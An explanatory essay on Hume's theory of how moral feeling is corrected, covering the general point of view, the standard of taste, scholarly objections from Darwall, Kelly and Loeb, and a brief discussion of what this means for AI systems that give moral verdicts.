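# Hume on correcting moral feeling: the general point of view, the true judges of taste, and the idea of an artificial moral judge

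## What problem does Hume's idea of corrected feeling solve?

David Hume (1711–1776) was a Scottish philosopher who held that moral judgements rest on feeling. On his account, we call a neighbour generous or treacherous because the thought of their character gives us pleasure or unease, and reasoning alone could never produce that judgement. Hume also held that some of these feelings are better than others, and that people correct them all the time. These claims seem to conflict. A belief can be mistaken because it can misrepresent the world. If a feeling represents nothing, it is hard to see what it could be mistaken about, or what a person who corrects it is correcting it towards.

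Hume took up the difficulty in three works over seventeen years. The first is Book 3 of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, on morals, which appeared in 1740, nearly two years after Books 1 and 2, according to G. J. Mattey's *Notes on Hume's Treatise*. He later recast his moral theory as *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the "moral Enquiry". The third work is the essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), about how one opinion of a poem can be better than another. Hume had promised to go on to politics and criticism in the *Treatise*, but it was not a success, and he handled those subjects piecemeal in short essays, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*. Scholars cite all three works by paragraph, so T 3.3.1.7 is the seventh paragraph of Book 3, Part 3, Section 1 of the *Treatise*, EPM 9.6 is the sixth paragraph of the *Enquiry*'s ninth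 section, and ST 7 is the seventh paragraph of the essay.

Late in life, Hume asked in a notice that his later pieces, rather than the *Treatise*, "may alone be regarded as containing his philosophical sentiments and principles". Project Gutenberg's *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* reprints the notice. Few commentators have followed this request, understandably on this topic, since Hume explains the correction of moral feeling at much greater length in the *Treatise*. Still, where the two books differ, the *Enquiry* is the better guide to his final view.

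### Why feeling and not reason

Hume's opponents were rationalists, who held that right and wrong are relations that any rational being can grasp, much as it grasps geometry. His ally against them, Francis Hutcheson, had already made emotion the foundation of moral judgement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* calls the core of Hume's case the Influence Argument. It holds that moral distinctions can influence what people do but reason alone cannot, so moral distinctions do not come from reason alone.

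The first step comes from common experience. People keep promises because they think they ought to, and refrain from things they think unjust. The argument depends mainly on the second step, which Hume had defended in Book 2, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, with the case of a merchant who adds up his accounts (T 2.3.3.2). The arithmetic shows him what sum will clear his debt, but it doesn't make him want to clear it. Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions" (T 2.3.3.4).

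A rationalist can escape the argument only by denying that reason is inert, as Hume himself noted in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* (T 3.1.1.7). This reply is more plausible than he made it sound, because by "reason" he meant only the discovery of truth or falsehood, about relations between ideas or about matters of fact (T 3.1.1.9). Someone who thinks, as Kant later did, that reason also includes seeing what one has reason to do will not accept that it is inert. Hume's argument therefore depends on his narrow definition of reason.

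Hume had a different argument that does not depend on motivation. He wrote at T 3.1.1.26 that if you examine a wilful murder for the fact you call vice, you will find only passions, motives, volitions and thoughts. You find the vice only when you look into yourself and find a feeling of disapproval. He compared vice and virtue to colours and sounds, which the philosophy of his day took to be perceptions in the mind and not qualities in objects. Hume was nervous about this passage and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, wrote to Hutcheson to ask whether he had put the point too strongly.

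Hume uses the example of a tree to argue that the vice does not lie in a relation between the facts (T 3.1.1.24). An oak drops a seed, which becomes a sapling that grows taller than its parent and kills it. In Hume's view, this case contains every relation that reason can find in the murder of a father, yet nobody blames the sapling. The obvious objection is that the sapling does not choose to kill its parent. Hume answers that a will is only a different cause of the same relations. This answer is inadequate, because a rationalist can say that the relevant relation holds between a choice and a person, and so never holds between trees. But Hume can still fairly challenge the rationalist to say exactly which relation that is and why it amounts to guilt.

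Reason still has a role in Hume's account. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to the moral Enquiry, he uses two killings to distinguish that role from the role of feeling (EPM App1.12). Oedipus killed Laius without knowing that Laius was his father, so he was wrong about a fact. Nero knew all the facts when he had his mother Agrippina killed, but he lacked the feeling that others have about the act. We use reason to find out who did what to whom and what a trait tends to lead to, and only then can a feeling of approval or blame settle the matter.

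It is easy to explain how a feeling is corrected when it rests on a false belief. A man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops longing for it when he learns that it tastes foul (T 2.3.3.7). Nero's feeling can't be corrected this way, because he has no false belief to remove. But Hume allowed for more than this sort of correction in *Of the General Principles of Morals*, since he compared morals to the fine arts, where "a false relish may frequently be corrected by argument and reflection" (EPM 1.9).

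### What the feeling is and where it comes from

Hume used "sentiment" to mean a feeling, and in moral contexts a feeling of approval or disapproval. He called the feeling of approval "approbation", a distinct kind of pleasure that arises from contemplating a person's character. Hume observed that good wine and good music both please us, but we don't call the wine harmonious (T 3.1.2.4). Approbation similarly differs from the pleasure of getting what one wants, because it arises only when someone considers a character "in general, without reference to our particular interest". For example, I may esteem an enemy's courage even though it harms me.

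Approbation is usually so faint that people mistake it for a thought. Hume's general explanation is that some feelings, the calm passions, disturb the mind so little that people credit reason with their effects (T 2.3.3.8). If he is right, this also explains why moral rationalism seems plausible when people examine their own minds.

Hume uses sympathy to explain why a stranger's character can please us. By sympathy he means the process by which the idea of another person's feeling becomes a feeling of one's own, not kindness or pity. Pitson's *Sympathy and Other Selves* describes it as for the most part a mechanism for communicating mental states and not itself a feeling. Hatred and mirth pass from person to person in the same way as grief.

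Hume's account of sympathy depends on his division of perceptions into impressions, which include sensations and passions, and ideas, which are fainter copies of impressions. The two differ only in force and liveliness. Hume gives the *Treatise*'s first full account of sympathy in *Of the love of fame* (T 2.1.11.3–7). When I see a frown or hear a groan, I infer a feeling behind it, and so I have an idea of that feeling. I am also always vividly aware of myself, and some of that vividness passes to whatever is related to me. Other people are related to me by resemblance, and more closely if they are near me or are my kin or countrymen. The added liveliness turns my idea of the feeling into the feeling itself.

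Hume's best example is surgery, which in 1740 was done without anaesthetic. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, he imagines being present before one of the more terrible operations (T 3.3.1.7). Someone lays out the instruments and puts the bandages in order, the irons are heating, and the patient and the assistants look anxious. Even before the surgery begins, the scene would fill him with pity and terror. His mind moves from the anxious faces to the fear that causes them, and from the hot irons to the pain they will cause. He never perceives anyone else's feeling directly, but infers it from its causes or effects.

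The same process produces approbation. Hume described a man whose skill in business has got him out of the greatest difficulties (T 3.3.1.25). The man is a stranger whose success brings Hume no benefit. Hume esteems him anyway, because the skill is a means to the man's happiness and sympathy makes that happiness agreeable to the onlooker. Hume meant this as a causal claim about human minds. His evidence is that the traits people praise turn out to benefit somebody.

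In the *Treatise*, Hume holds that, strictly, people approve of lasting traits. A single action counts "only as a sign of some quality or character", and an action that comes from nothing durable in the person has no effect on love or hatred (T 3.3.1.4). Actions are better signs than words or wishes (T 3.3.1.5). In ordinary talk, however, people often condemn particular deeds, and Hume was less strict in the *Enquiry*, where he defined virtue as any "mental action or quality" that gives a spectator the sentiment of approbation (EPM App1.10).

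Hume listed four sources of moral approval for a trait: it may be useful to others, useful to the person who has it, agreeable to others, or agreeable to the person who has it (T 3.3.1.30). He illustrated them in the Conclusion of the moral *Enquiry*, where four guests praise a bride's new husband, Cleanthes (EPM 9.2). The first praises his fair and kind treatment of everyone he deals with, which is useful to others. The second mentions his hard work at the law, which will bring him advancement. The third met him at a party and found him witty without affectation, which is agreeable to the company. The fourth knows him well and describes a steady cheerfulness that has carried him through misfortune and is a pleasure to Cleanthes himself.

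Hume's list of virtues is wider than most people's idea of morality, since it includes wit. It excludes fasting, celibacy and penance, which many people have revered. Hume argued that they do no good and give no pleasure to anyone, and so belong among the vices (EPM 9.3). A monk would feel differently, so Hume needs a reason to rank his own feeling above the monk's.

### If every feeling is right

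Hume states the problem most sharply in *Of the Standard of Taste* (ST 7), where he attributes it to an unnamed "species of philosophy". If a thousand people hold different opinions on a question of fact, at most one opinion is true, because an opinion refers to something beyond itself that it can match or fail to match. But if the same thousand people have different feelings about a poem, on this view they are all right, because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself and is real whenever someone has it. Nobody therefore has any business regulating anyone else's feelings.

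Hume did not endorse this conclusion, but he was committed to its premises. At T 2.3.3.5 he had written that a passion contains no "representative quality", and that his anger no more refers to another object than his being thirsty or over five feet tall does. If vice also lies in the spectator's feeling, as he claimed, then Nero's indifference to his mother's murder seems no more mistaken than everyone else's horror. Yet in the passage on Nero, Hume wrote that others feel that horror "from the rectitude of our disposition". Rectitude is correctness, so he needs an account of what makes a disposition correct.

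Hume first appeals to what people actually think. Anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet and translator, level with Milton would seem as absurd as someone who called a molehill as high as Tenerife (ST 8). People invoke the principle that all tastes are equal when two works are close in merit and forget it when the works are far apart. This shows that nobody lives by the principle, but not that anyone is entitled to reject it. Hume's other pair of authors gives reason for caution, since he thought it equally absurd to rank Bunyan level with Addison, and plenty of good critics since have ranked Bunyan higher.

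At ST 12, Hume compares taste to the perception of flavour and colour. A man with a fever does not trust his palate, and a man with jaundice does not trust his judgement of colours. People call the colour a thing has in daylight to a healthy eye its real colour, even if they also believe that colour exists only in the senses. A colour experience can therefore be defective without misrepresenting anything, as long as there is a standard for a healthy perceiver and proper viewing conditions. Feelings could have a standard of the same kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly counts Hume as neither a realist about value nor a relativist, because he denied that judgements of value have the objectivity of matters of fact but insisted that some are superior to others.

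The colour comparison is incomplete, because someone still has to say what health and daylight are for a moral feeling. Moral feeling needs such a standard because sympathy is naturally uneven. Closeness strengthens it regardless of merit, so people feel more for their acquaintances than for strangers. Yet they give the same approval to the same qualities "in China as in England", an objection Hume raises against his own account at T 3.3.1.14. If approval were simply sympathy, it should fade with distance, but people use moral language on the assumption that it doesn't. Hume says at EPM 9.6 that a man who calls someone his enemy speaks only for himself, but when he calls the same person vicious he expects everyone who hears him to agree.

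Hume gave two standards for correcting feeling. In the *Treatise*, the standard is a steady and general point of view, from which the judge sets aside his own interest and his distance from the people he judges. In the essay on taste, it is a critic with five traits, including delicacy, that qualify him to judge.

### Who else needs an answer

Philosophers who follow Hume on feeling inherit the problem. Expressivism is the view that moral claims express attitudes and do not describe moral facts. If "cruelty is wrong" merely reported the speaker's disapproval, it would be true whenever someone who disapproved of cruelty said it, and someone who sincerely said the opposite would also be speaking the truth. Expressivists avoid this by holding that the sentence voices the disapproval rather than reports it, so the two speakers disagree in the way two people do when they want to take the same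 car to different towns. But people also say that they used to be wrong about something, and worry that they may be wrong now. An expressivist cannot explain this by saying that the newer attitude fits the moral facts better. The British philosopher Simon Blackburn, one of expressivism's best-known defenders, tries to justify talk of moral error and improvement from attitudes alone, a project he calls quasi-realism. For that he needs a way to rank attitudes, for instance by how well informed or how impartial they are. He accepts that the ranking is itself an evaluation, which people make from inside the commitments they already have. Critics find that circular, and Hume's two standards are early attempts to show that the circle need not be vicious.

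The question now matters in practice too, because people ask AI systems moral questions and get verdicts back. An artificial moral judge is a system whose makers intend people, or other systems, to rely on such verdicts. Its makers will want to know when it is wrong. They could check a weather forecast against the weather, but if Hume is right, there is no moral fact of that kind to check a verdict against. There are only a great many conflicting human verdicts, some of which come from spite, ignorance or partiality. A system that reproduced their average would reproduce those faults as well, so its makers need some way to sort better verdicts from worse. If the system has no feelings, they also face a difficulty that Hume's human judges did not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from his argument that purely rational beings with no feelings could not understand the difference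 between virtue and vice. A machine without feelings might discover the fact Oedipus lacked, that the old man he killed at the crossroads was his father. To reach a moral verdict, it would also have to predict what a well-placed human being would feel, and Hume never had to consider whether predicting a sentiment is an adequate substitute for feeling it.

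## How does the general point of view correct a moral feeling?

Hume claims that approval comes from sympathy. But sympathy fades with distance, while people esteem the same qualities equally wherever they find them. Hume considers the objection that esteem must therefore have some other source (T 3.3.1.14), which the Hume scholar Rachel Cohon calls the variability objection.

### Hume's answer

Hume first pointed out that nobody can take as lively a pleasure in the virtues of someone who lived in Greece two thousand years ago as in those of a close friend, wherever the pleasure comes from (T 3.3.1.15). Hutcheson, who traced approval to a special moral sense, would have to explain the same fact. But Hume went too far in claiming that the objection has equal force against "every other system". A rationalist who thinks that reason perceives merit has no fluctuating feeling to explain, so the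 reply works only on someone who already accepts that approval is a feeling.

Hume's main answer explains how our esteem for someone can stay the same while our feelings change. Our situations keep changing, and a stranger may soon become a familiar acquaintance, so anyone who judged by present feeling would have to revise his verdict on a character that had not changed. People also differ in their relation to the same person, who may be a friend to one and a stranger to another. If each called that person "generous" or "cruel" according to his own feeling, they would constantly contradict each other. To prevent this, Hume wrote, "we fix on some steady and general points of view", and place ourselves there in thought whatever our actual position (T 3.3.1.15). He added that without such corrections we could not use language or communicate our sentiments to one another (T 3.3.1.16).

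Hume exaggerates when he claims that people could not talk to one another without a shared standpoint. People manage well with words whose use depends on the speaker, such as "nearby" or "my rival", and a community that had only words of this kind for character could still hold a conversation. But its members would have no way to ask one question about a person that everyone present could try to answer together, and people need to do that when they choose a magistrate or decide whom to trust with money. So Hume's argument does give people a good practical reason to share a standpoint.

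Hume chooses the standpoint of the people who have dealings with the person being judged. We praise or blame someone for the influence of his character on them (T 3.3.1.17). Hume argues for this choice largely by elimination (T 3.3.1.30). Every spectator has different interests, so no spectator's own interest can serve as a measure for all. That leaves the interests of the person himself and of those connected with him, later called the "narrow circle". Who exactly belongs to this circle is disputed. These interests move us more faintly than our own, but they are the same for every spectator.

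A judge who takes up this standpoint makes two adjustments, which Hume ran together. He discounts his distance from the person he is judging and leaves out his own stake in the matter. A merchant will be angry with a competitor who wins a contract from him. But Hume observed that people do not blame a man for opposing them when his own interest is at stake, because they know some selfishness is part of human nature and make allowance for it (T 3.3.1.17).

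### The comparison with the senses

Hume thought we make the same kind of correction outside morals. A beautiful face gives us less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but we don't say it has become less beautiful. We know how it would affect us up close, and "by that reflection" we correct its momentary appearance (T 3.3.1.15).

Hume applied the same reasoning to a servant and Marcus Brutus, the Roman senator who helped to kill Julius Caesar and whom Hume called a renowned patriot (T 3.3.1.16). A diligent and faithful servant may excite stronger love and kindness in his master than Brutus does as a figure in a history book. But the master doesn't conclude that the servant has the more praiseworthy character, because he knows that he would feel much more affection and admiration for Brutus if he came equally near to him. Similarly, when people condemn a crime in ancient history as severely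 as a recent one in their neighbourhood, they mean that the old crime would rouse as much disapproval if it were equally close (T 3.3.1.18).

In the moral *Enquiry* Hume compared the correction of feeling to the correction of sight (EPM 5.41). Chamberlain, in *Hume on Calm Passions, Moral Sentiments, and the "Common Point of View"*, illustrates the comparison with a mountain. As a traveller approaches, the mountain takes up more of his view, but he calls it large throughout because he relies on a settled belief about its size. The illustration helps only up to a point, because the traveller's belief is about a size that a surveyor could measure. On Hume's account, nobody can measure Brutus's merit in that way, since it does not exist apart from what people would feel.

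Colour, to which Hume also compared taste, is therefore a closer parallel. Sayre-McCord (2014), in *Hume and Smith on Sympathy, Approbation, and Moral Judgment*, takes it as Hume's model. A thing has no blueness apart from how it looks, and how it looks to a normal eye in normal light sets the standard for its colour. A defender of those conditions therefore can't justify them by saying that they lead to correct answers, and has to give some other reason for choosing them. Sayre-McCord finds Hume's reason in the pattern of judgements that people already make. We feel a warmer regard for a statesman who serves our own country in our own time than for one who served a remote nation, yet we admit that their merit may be equal (EPM 5.41). We also fault people who ignore this difference between regard and merit, as when someone praises a mediocre official because he is a cousin. The general point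 of view is the standard that would make sense of both habits.

This gives Hume a reply to the worry that a feeling represents nothing, so there is nothing to correct it against. The master who prefers his servant to Brutus has not misrepresented anything. But if he calls the servant the better man, he is answering a question about how the two would compare from a shared position by reporting how they affect him from his own.

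### A worked example

To illustrate the procedure with invented numbers, suppose that the strength of a raw feeling equals the merit of the person judged divided by his distance from the judge. The servant has a merit of 4 and lives in the house, at a distance of 1. Brutus has a merit of 10 but lived long ago, at a distance of 5.

| | Merit | Actual distance | Raw feeling | Feeling with both at distance 1 | Feeling with both at distance 5 |
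|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servant | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Brutus | 10 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

The master's raw feeling for the servant is twice as strong as his feeling for Brutus. Once he compares them at the same distance, his feeling for Brutus is two and a half times as strong as his feeling for the servant. Any distance gives the same result, because a shared distance cancels out of the comparison. This may be why Hume could write of "points of view" in the plural without saying how near the judge should imagine himself to be.

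The cancellation depends on the assumption that distance weakens every feeling in the same proportion, and Hume's own example of the face gives reason to doubt it. A face with bold features may look better than one with fine features at twenty paces but worse at arm's length. Characters may be similar, since people can recognise courage in battle centuries later, but only members of the household see someone's patience with a tiresome relative. If so, the judge has to know which distance is right, as well as put the servant and Brutus at the same distance. Hume assumed that the right distance for faces is close up, but this is less plausible for characters, since people who are close to someone often overlook his faults.

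The column headed "merit" could also mislead, because it looks like a quantity that exists before anyone feels anything, which Hume can't allow. For Hume, Brutus's 10 is only the feeling that Brutus would produce in someone at distance 1. The master has never stood next to Brutus, so he has to estimate that feeling from what historians report and from his experience of people who seem similar. His estimate can go wrong for reasons other than distance. Hume mentions the judge's present mood (T 3.3.1.16), and Sayre-McCord quotes his remark in the *Enquiry* that "an eloquent recital of the case" also affects approval, so a reader who knows Brutus from Shakespeare has to subtract whatever feeling Shakespeare's telling added.

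Self-interest has to be corrected differently from distance. Suppose the merchant's competitor has a merit of 5 and stands at distance 1, and the lost contract produces a resentment of 8. The merchant's raw feeling is 5 minus 8, or −3. Changing the distance won't correct this, so he has to leave out the resentment altogether. Even then, the calculation doesn't determine what he will go on to feel. Hume conceded that feelings often resist correction, so the master may conclude that Brutus deserves more admiration and still be fonder of his servant.

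The formula's most serious simplification is that it gives each person only one distance from the judge. On Hume's theory, approval reaches the judge through the people whom a character benefits or harms. There may be many of them, at different distances from the judge.

### Darwall's objection

The American philosopher Stephen Darwall argues in his lecture notes, *History of Modern Ethics*, that we feel more strongly about a person near us than about someone with the same character from another age because we are psychologically closer to the people affected by the nearer person's qualities. If that is right, it is hard to see how sympathising with those people could remove the variation in our feelings. Ben-Moshe, in *Hume's General Point of View*, credits a footnote that Darwall published in 1994 with the objection that sympathy with a person's associates will vary with the judge's distance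 from them, just as sympathy with the person himself does.

A landlord might be kind to one tenant, who gains 6 from his character, and harsh to another, who loses 8. Anna is the first tenant's cousin and has never met the second, so she is at distance 1 from the first and distance 4 from the second. Her sympathetic feeling is 6/1 − 8/4 = 4, and she approves of the landlord. Robert is an old friend of the second tenant and a stranger to the first. His feeling is 6/4 − 8/1 = −6.5, and he condemns the landlord. Neither rents from the landlord or has anything to gain from him. Both have set aside their own interests and sympathised with the people who deal with him, as Hume asked, and they still disagree.

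Hume thought that this could not happen, because the interests of the person judged and of his associates are the only ones that appear "the same to every spectator" (T 3.3.1.30). In one sense he was right, since Anna and Robert are looking at the same two tenants and could agree on every fact about the rent and the repairs. But Hume needed their feelings to agree as well, and looking at the same people does not guarantee that. Ben-Moshe adds that the problem affects sympathy with the person being judged. Hume counted a trait's benefits to its owner in its favour, and the landlord's sister will feel his profits more keenly than a stranger will.

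According to Ben-Moshe, Cohon argues that Hume wanted only to explain why moral judgements are so uniform, not to say when they are justified. But if sympathy with the associates varies from one spectator to the next, it can't explain the uniformity either.

### Can Hume answer it?

Hume answers this problem in a passage that Ben-Moshe does not mention when stating it. In judging a character, Hume wrote, we do not consider whether "the persons, affected by the qualities" are our acquaintances or strangers, countrymen or foreigners (T 3.3.1.17). This extends the correction for distance to the associates. Anna and Robert should each imagine both tenants at the same distance. If that distance is 1, both get 6 − 8 = −2, a mild disapproval of the landlord.

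This answers the objection in principle, but it means that sympathy with the associates, which Hume had recommended as the standpoint a judge should adopt after leaving his own, also needs correcting. That sympathy can't supply the rule for its own correction. The rule that each tenant counts equally has to come from somewhere else, presumably from the practical need to agree that motivated the procedure. Anna will also find the rule difficult to follow. She has heard about the kind repairs over many family dinners and knows the other tenant only as a name, so even if she means to weigh them equally, she will be comparing a detailed picture with a vague one.

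Anna's task may be easier on Sayre-McCord's reading, in which the judge considers the usual effects of a kind of character and ignores the actual effects of this particular person. Anna should then ask what a landlord who plays favourites usually does to his tenants, leaving aside her cousin and Robert's friend. There is good evidence for this reading, because Hume held that we separate a person's disposition from his fortune, and he said that "the case is the same" when we correct for distance (T 3.3.1.21).

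The weak point is the step before the question, where Anna has to decide what kind of landlord he is. She has learned about him mostly from her cousin, so she may well classify him as generous with an occasional lapse, while Robert classifies him as a bully with one favourite. Sympathy is also stronger towards people who resemble us, so imagined tenants are not all equally distant. A judge who pictures a typical tenant will probably picture someone like the people she knows.

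Chamberlain goes further and denies that moral approval varies with distance. Hume's general rules are habits of association that carry the mind from a kind of cause to its usual effect. Chamberlain argues that once we classify a trait as, say, benevolence, these habits produce the same calm approval wherever its owner lives. Love, gratitude and anger do vary. Taking up the common point of view then only means choosing moral language, which expresses the calm approval and leaves out the other feelings. If he is right, Darwall's objection does not apply, because the judge's distance from the associates never affected her approval.

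Hume's comparison of the servant and Brutus counts in favour of this reading, because he wrote there of "love and kindness" and "affection and admiration", not of approval. But he introduced the same example by saying that "all sentiments of blame or praise are variable" with nearness and remoteness (T 3.3.1.16), and a few pages later he wrote of correcting "the different sentiments of virtue" (T 3.3.1.21). Chamberlain acknowledges that parts of the *Treatise* point the other way, leaves open what Hume intended in that book, and rests his case on the *Enquiry*. His reading is hard to accept as an account of the *Treatise*. It also relies mainly on how a judge classifies a trait. In Chamberlain's own example, a man who never spends money on social occasions looks prudent until a colleague remarks that he takes no interest in other people, and then he looks selfish. Two judges who are close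 to different associates may never agree on which word applies.

Other defenders of Hume have tried to improve the standpoint itself. Ben-Moshe discusses the idea that we should view a person through the eyes of an idealised version of anyone's acquaintances. This would remove the variation, but he points out that Hume wanted to judge people among the associates they actually have. Annette Baier and Christine Korsgaard suggest that our moral sense is vindicated because it survives our own scrutiny. Ben-Moshe replies that scrutiny can be as biased as the feelings it examines. Besides, Anna and Robert might each examine their own way of judging and be content with it.

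Ben-Moshe himself proposes that the judges talk to each other. Each first sympathises with at least some of the people around the person judged. They then pool what they know and compare their reactions, so that each can see how his position has affected him. Anna would learn about the harsh treatment of the second tenant, and she would notice that Robert, who has no tie to her cousin, is much less impressed by the repairs. Ben-Moshe offers this as a reconstruction that draws on Hume's later work, not as the theory of the *Treatise*. It is the most practical of the replies, since the judges can actually do it. But conversation removes a bias only if someone taking part does not share it. If everyone who discusses the landlord is related to the first tenant, they will quickly agree, and the second tenant will be no better off.

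## Whose interests count when a character is judged from the general point of view?

The landlord's second tenant pays him rent, so the tenant's interests clearly count when we judge the landlord. Suppose the landlord also pollutes a stream, and people downstream who have never met him drink from it. It is much less clear whether Hume's judge should consider their interests.

Hume describes the people whose interests count as "those who have an intercourse with any person" (T 3.3.1.17), those who have "any commerce" with him (T 3.3.1.18), "persons, who have a connexion with him" (T 3.3.1.30) and "that narrow circle, in which any person moves" (T 3.3.3.2). These phrases pick out different groups. "Intercourse" and "commerce" meant dealings of any kind, so a shopkeeper who served a man once would qualify. A "connexion" suggests kinship, friendship or employment, and a "narrow circle" suggests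 a few people who see each other often. People downstream whose water a man fouls belong to none of these groups, unless fouling their water counts as having dealings with them.

### Why Hume kept the circle narrow

Hume counted only the interests of a person and his associates partly because spectators need to agree, and he thought only those interests look the same to every spectator. But the interests of everybody the landlord affects, including the people downstream, are also the same whoever is looking. The need for agreement is a reason to settle on some group, and a large group would meet that need equally well.

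Hume's other reason concerns what we can fairly expect of people. We know from experience that generosity seldom extends beyond friends and family or, at most, one's native country (T 3.3.3.2), so "we expect not any impossibilities" from a man and approve of him if he is useful within his own sphere. This is a better argument, since a mother who feeds her children and sends nothing to a famine abroad is not a bad person. But the argument only excuses a failure to help. It takes very little generosity to leave strangers alone, so the landlord can't appeal to the limits of human nature to excuse what he does to the stream.

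Hume didn't distinguish between helping and harming here, but he did count harm to outsiders in one example. Most people admire military glory, he wrote, while "men of cool reflection" think of the ruined provinces and sacked cities (T 3.3.2.15). As long as we keep these evils in view, we are more inclined to hate the hero's ambition than to admire it. The inhabitants of a sacked city are not the hero's friends or countrymen, yet their suffering counts against him. Hume added that when we turn to the hero himself, his character is so dazzling that our sympathy with him overpowers the pain we feel at the harm he does. This describes how people tend to feel and gives no reason to think that the dazzled spectator judges better than the cool one.

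Hume also wrote that we approve of the social virtues because we care about the interest of society, and that only sympathy can make us care about it (T 3.3.1.11). So the *Treatise* contains two answers to the question of whose interests count, the circle of the person judged and society, and Hume did not explain which should prevail when they conflict.

Hume's remark about "every sensible creature" seems to point to a third answer, that all feeling beings, animals included, have a place in the moral standard. He was discussing a stranger with a talent for business, whose happiness, he said, concerned him no further than that of every human being and every creature that can feel (T 3.3.1.25). In context, he meant only that he had no special tie to the man. Still, the remark shows that he set no outer limit to sympathy. His procedure for judging narrows the circle, and he could have widened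 the circle without changing his account of human psychology.

### Divided and biased circles

Even within the circle, a person's associates may have very different experiences of him. Hume knew that people have several roles, and wrote that when we list someone's good qualities, we mention what makes him a safe companion, a gentle master or an indulgent father, and so consider him "with all his relations in society" (T 3.3.3.9). Ben-Moshe, who builds his own proposal on this passage, reports Rachel Cohon's objection that a person may show different traits to different associates. A lawyer might be patient with his clients and savage to his clerks. His clients would truthfully describe him as patient, but a judge who sympathised only with them would misjudge his character.

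Hume offered a test that would take the clerks' interests into account. A person's character is perfect if there is "no relation of life" in which I could not wish to stand to him, and if he fails himself as little as he fails others (T 3.3.3.9). Nobody would wish to be the lawyer's clerk, so the lawyer fails. The test is good for finding faults but doesn't help weigh them against merits. Nearly everyone fails it, and a judge still has to decide how far patience with forty clients makes up for savagery to two clerks.

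The test is more useful for outsiders than Hume seems to have noticed. By a "relation of life" he probably meant that of husband, friend or master, but I can also ask whether I would wish to be someone's prisoner or to live downstream from him. To answer, I have to imagine being the outsider, whether or not the person I am judging has ever met that outsider.

Members of a circle may also be biased, an objection that Ben-Moshe credits to Jacqueline Taylor. Hume has a partial answer, since his judge sympathises with what the associates enjoy and suffer and need not accept their opinions. A servant taught that masters may hit their servants might call her master a good man, but the blows still hurt her. But Hume believed that opinions spread by sympathy too. Someone who comes near me "diffuses on me all his opinions", he wrote, and even a man's view of his own merit affects my view of it (T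 3.3.2.2). A judge who imagines himself among the servants may therefore take on their excuses for the master along with their pain.

Some biases also affect what people enjoy. If a man's friends delight in his mockery of a despised minority, their pleasure is real, and Hume counts being agreeable to others as a merit. The people he mocks are absent, so a judge who attends to his friends may never learn of the hurt he causes.

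### Kelly's objection

Erin Kelly (2004), in *Stability and Partiality in Hume's Moral Philosophy*, argued that on Louis Loeb's reading of Hume, a community could leave whole groups out of its sympathy and have no reason to correct this. According to Loeb, Hume held that a moral judgement is justified when it comes from a way of judging that tends to give stable results. People feel uneasy when their verdicts on a character shift with their own situation, and they take up the general point of view to remove the unease.

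Kelly worries about people who never feel uneasy. If ignorance, prejudice or nationalism keeps outsiders at a constant distance, insiders' verdicts won't shift, and the insiders will feel no pressure to correct them. She gives three examples. Wartime propaganda dwells on how different the enemy is from us, and the American public, which saw almost nothing of the prisoners at Guantanamo Bay, barely gave them moral status. Felons disappear from society, so most people know only their crimes, and politicians exploit racial stereotypes and the fear of crime. The residents of a wealthy community ban high-density housing to protect their quality of life, without considering how this worsens inequalities in education. Kelly thinks people can do all this without making obvious factual mistakes.

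The housing ban may be the hardest example for Hume, because residents can vote for it without disliking anyone. They are good neighbours who benefit the people around them. The families the ban harms never move in, so they never join the circle of anyone who voted for it.

Hume held that a trait is a virtue or a vice only because of the feeling it arouses. Kelly also concluded from this that if we feel nothing about people beyond our awareness, their traits are neither virtues nor vices, even if we praise the same traits in our friends.

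Kelly considered whether Hume would do better on Korsgaard's reading, which bases the authority of morality on reflection. A person who reflected might notice that outsiders resemble the people he already cares about, and extend his concern to them. But Kelly found no compelling evidence that Hume thought the moral sense prompts this kind of reflection. His remark that the moral sense gains force when it approves of its own origins (T 3.3.6.3) is about morality as a whole. She concluded that there is substantial support for Loeb's reading, and that this is bad for Hume, because a person can have a settled mind and still fail to give others the consideration they are due.

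### Loeb's reply

Loeb (2004), in *Stability and Justification in Hume's Treatise, Another Look*, answered that the judge imagines himself as a member of the circle of the person judged and sympathises from there. On the usual reading, the judge stays where he is and sympathises with that person's associates. Loeb thinks this cannot be right, because the judge's own distance from the associates can still vary, a problem Darwall also raised. On Loeb's reading, the judge feels most for the other members of the circle, less for their countrymen and less again for foreigners. Everyone whom the trait typically affects has some weight, which depends on their closeness to the circle and not on where the real judge lives.

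Loeb calls this a weighted universalism. He admits that it is partial but counts this in its favour, because he thinks Hume rightly saw ordinary moral judgement as partial in the same way. The judge is impartial only in that he sets aside his own ties and interests.

This is a good answer to Kelly's puzzle about the traits of outsiders. A government's secret prisoner still has fellow prisoners and a family, and his kindness is a virtue if it would please someone placed among them. People outside may be unable to tell whether he is kind, but Loeb says this is the right result, since they know nothing about his character.

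Loeb then asked how much the judge must know. A judge who knew everything would not overlook anybody, but Hume didn't demand the impossible of the people being judged, so he would hardly demand it of their judges. A judge who knew only what a typical member of the circle knows would share the circle's ignorance. Loeb settled on readily available information, because a verdict that ignores it is likely to change as soon as someone mentions it. He also held that people take up the general point of view as a general rule, not only when they feel a conflict, so a prejudice that causes them no conflict doesn't excuse them from it.

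The requirement should help with the housing ban, since the residents could easily find out whom the ban affects. It does much less for the secret prisoner, because a government that conceals its prisoners keeps information about them from being readily available. Loeb's judge may therefore be blameless for ignoring them.

Loeb also considered prejudice that survives good information, such as an aversion to people with a purely cosmetic disfigurement. If the disfigured person belongs to the circle, Loeb expected family affection and friendship to outweigh the aversion. If the person is a stranger, he argued, the bias can take away only a little, because virtue requires little generosity to strangers. This is the weakest part of his reply, because it has the same gap as Hume's argument from limited generosity. Strangers may not expect many gifts from us, but they lose a great deal if bias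 makes us indifferent to their injuries.

Loeb had a better suggestion. The judge considers each person only as a relative, friend, acquaintance, countryman or foreigner, and ignores other particulars, such as a disfigurement. Each of these groups fits roughly inside the next, and sympathy weakens in the same order, so the judge can count everyone exactly once. Loeb leaves out groups such as trades and religions, which cut across this order.

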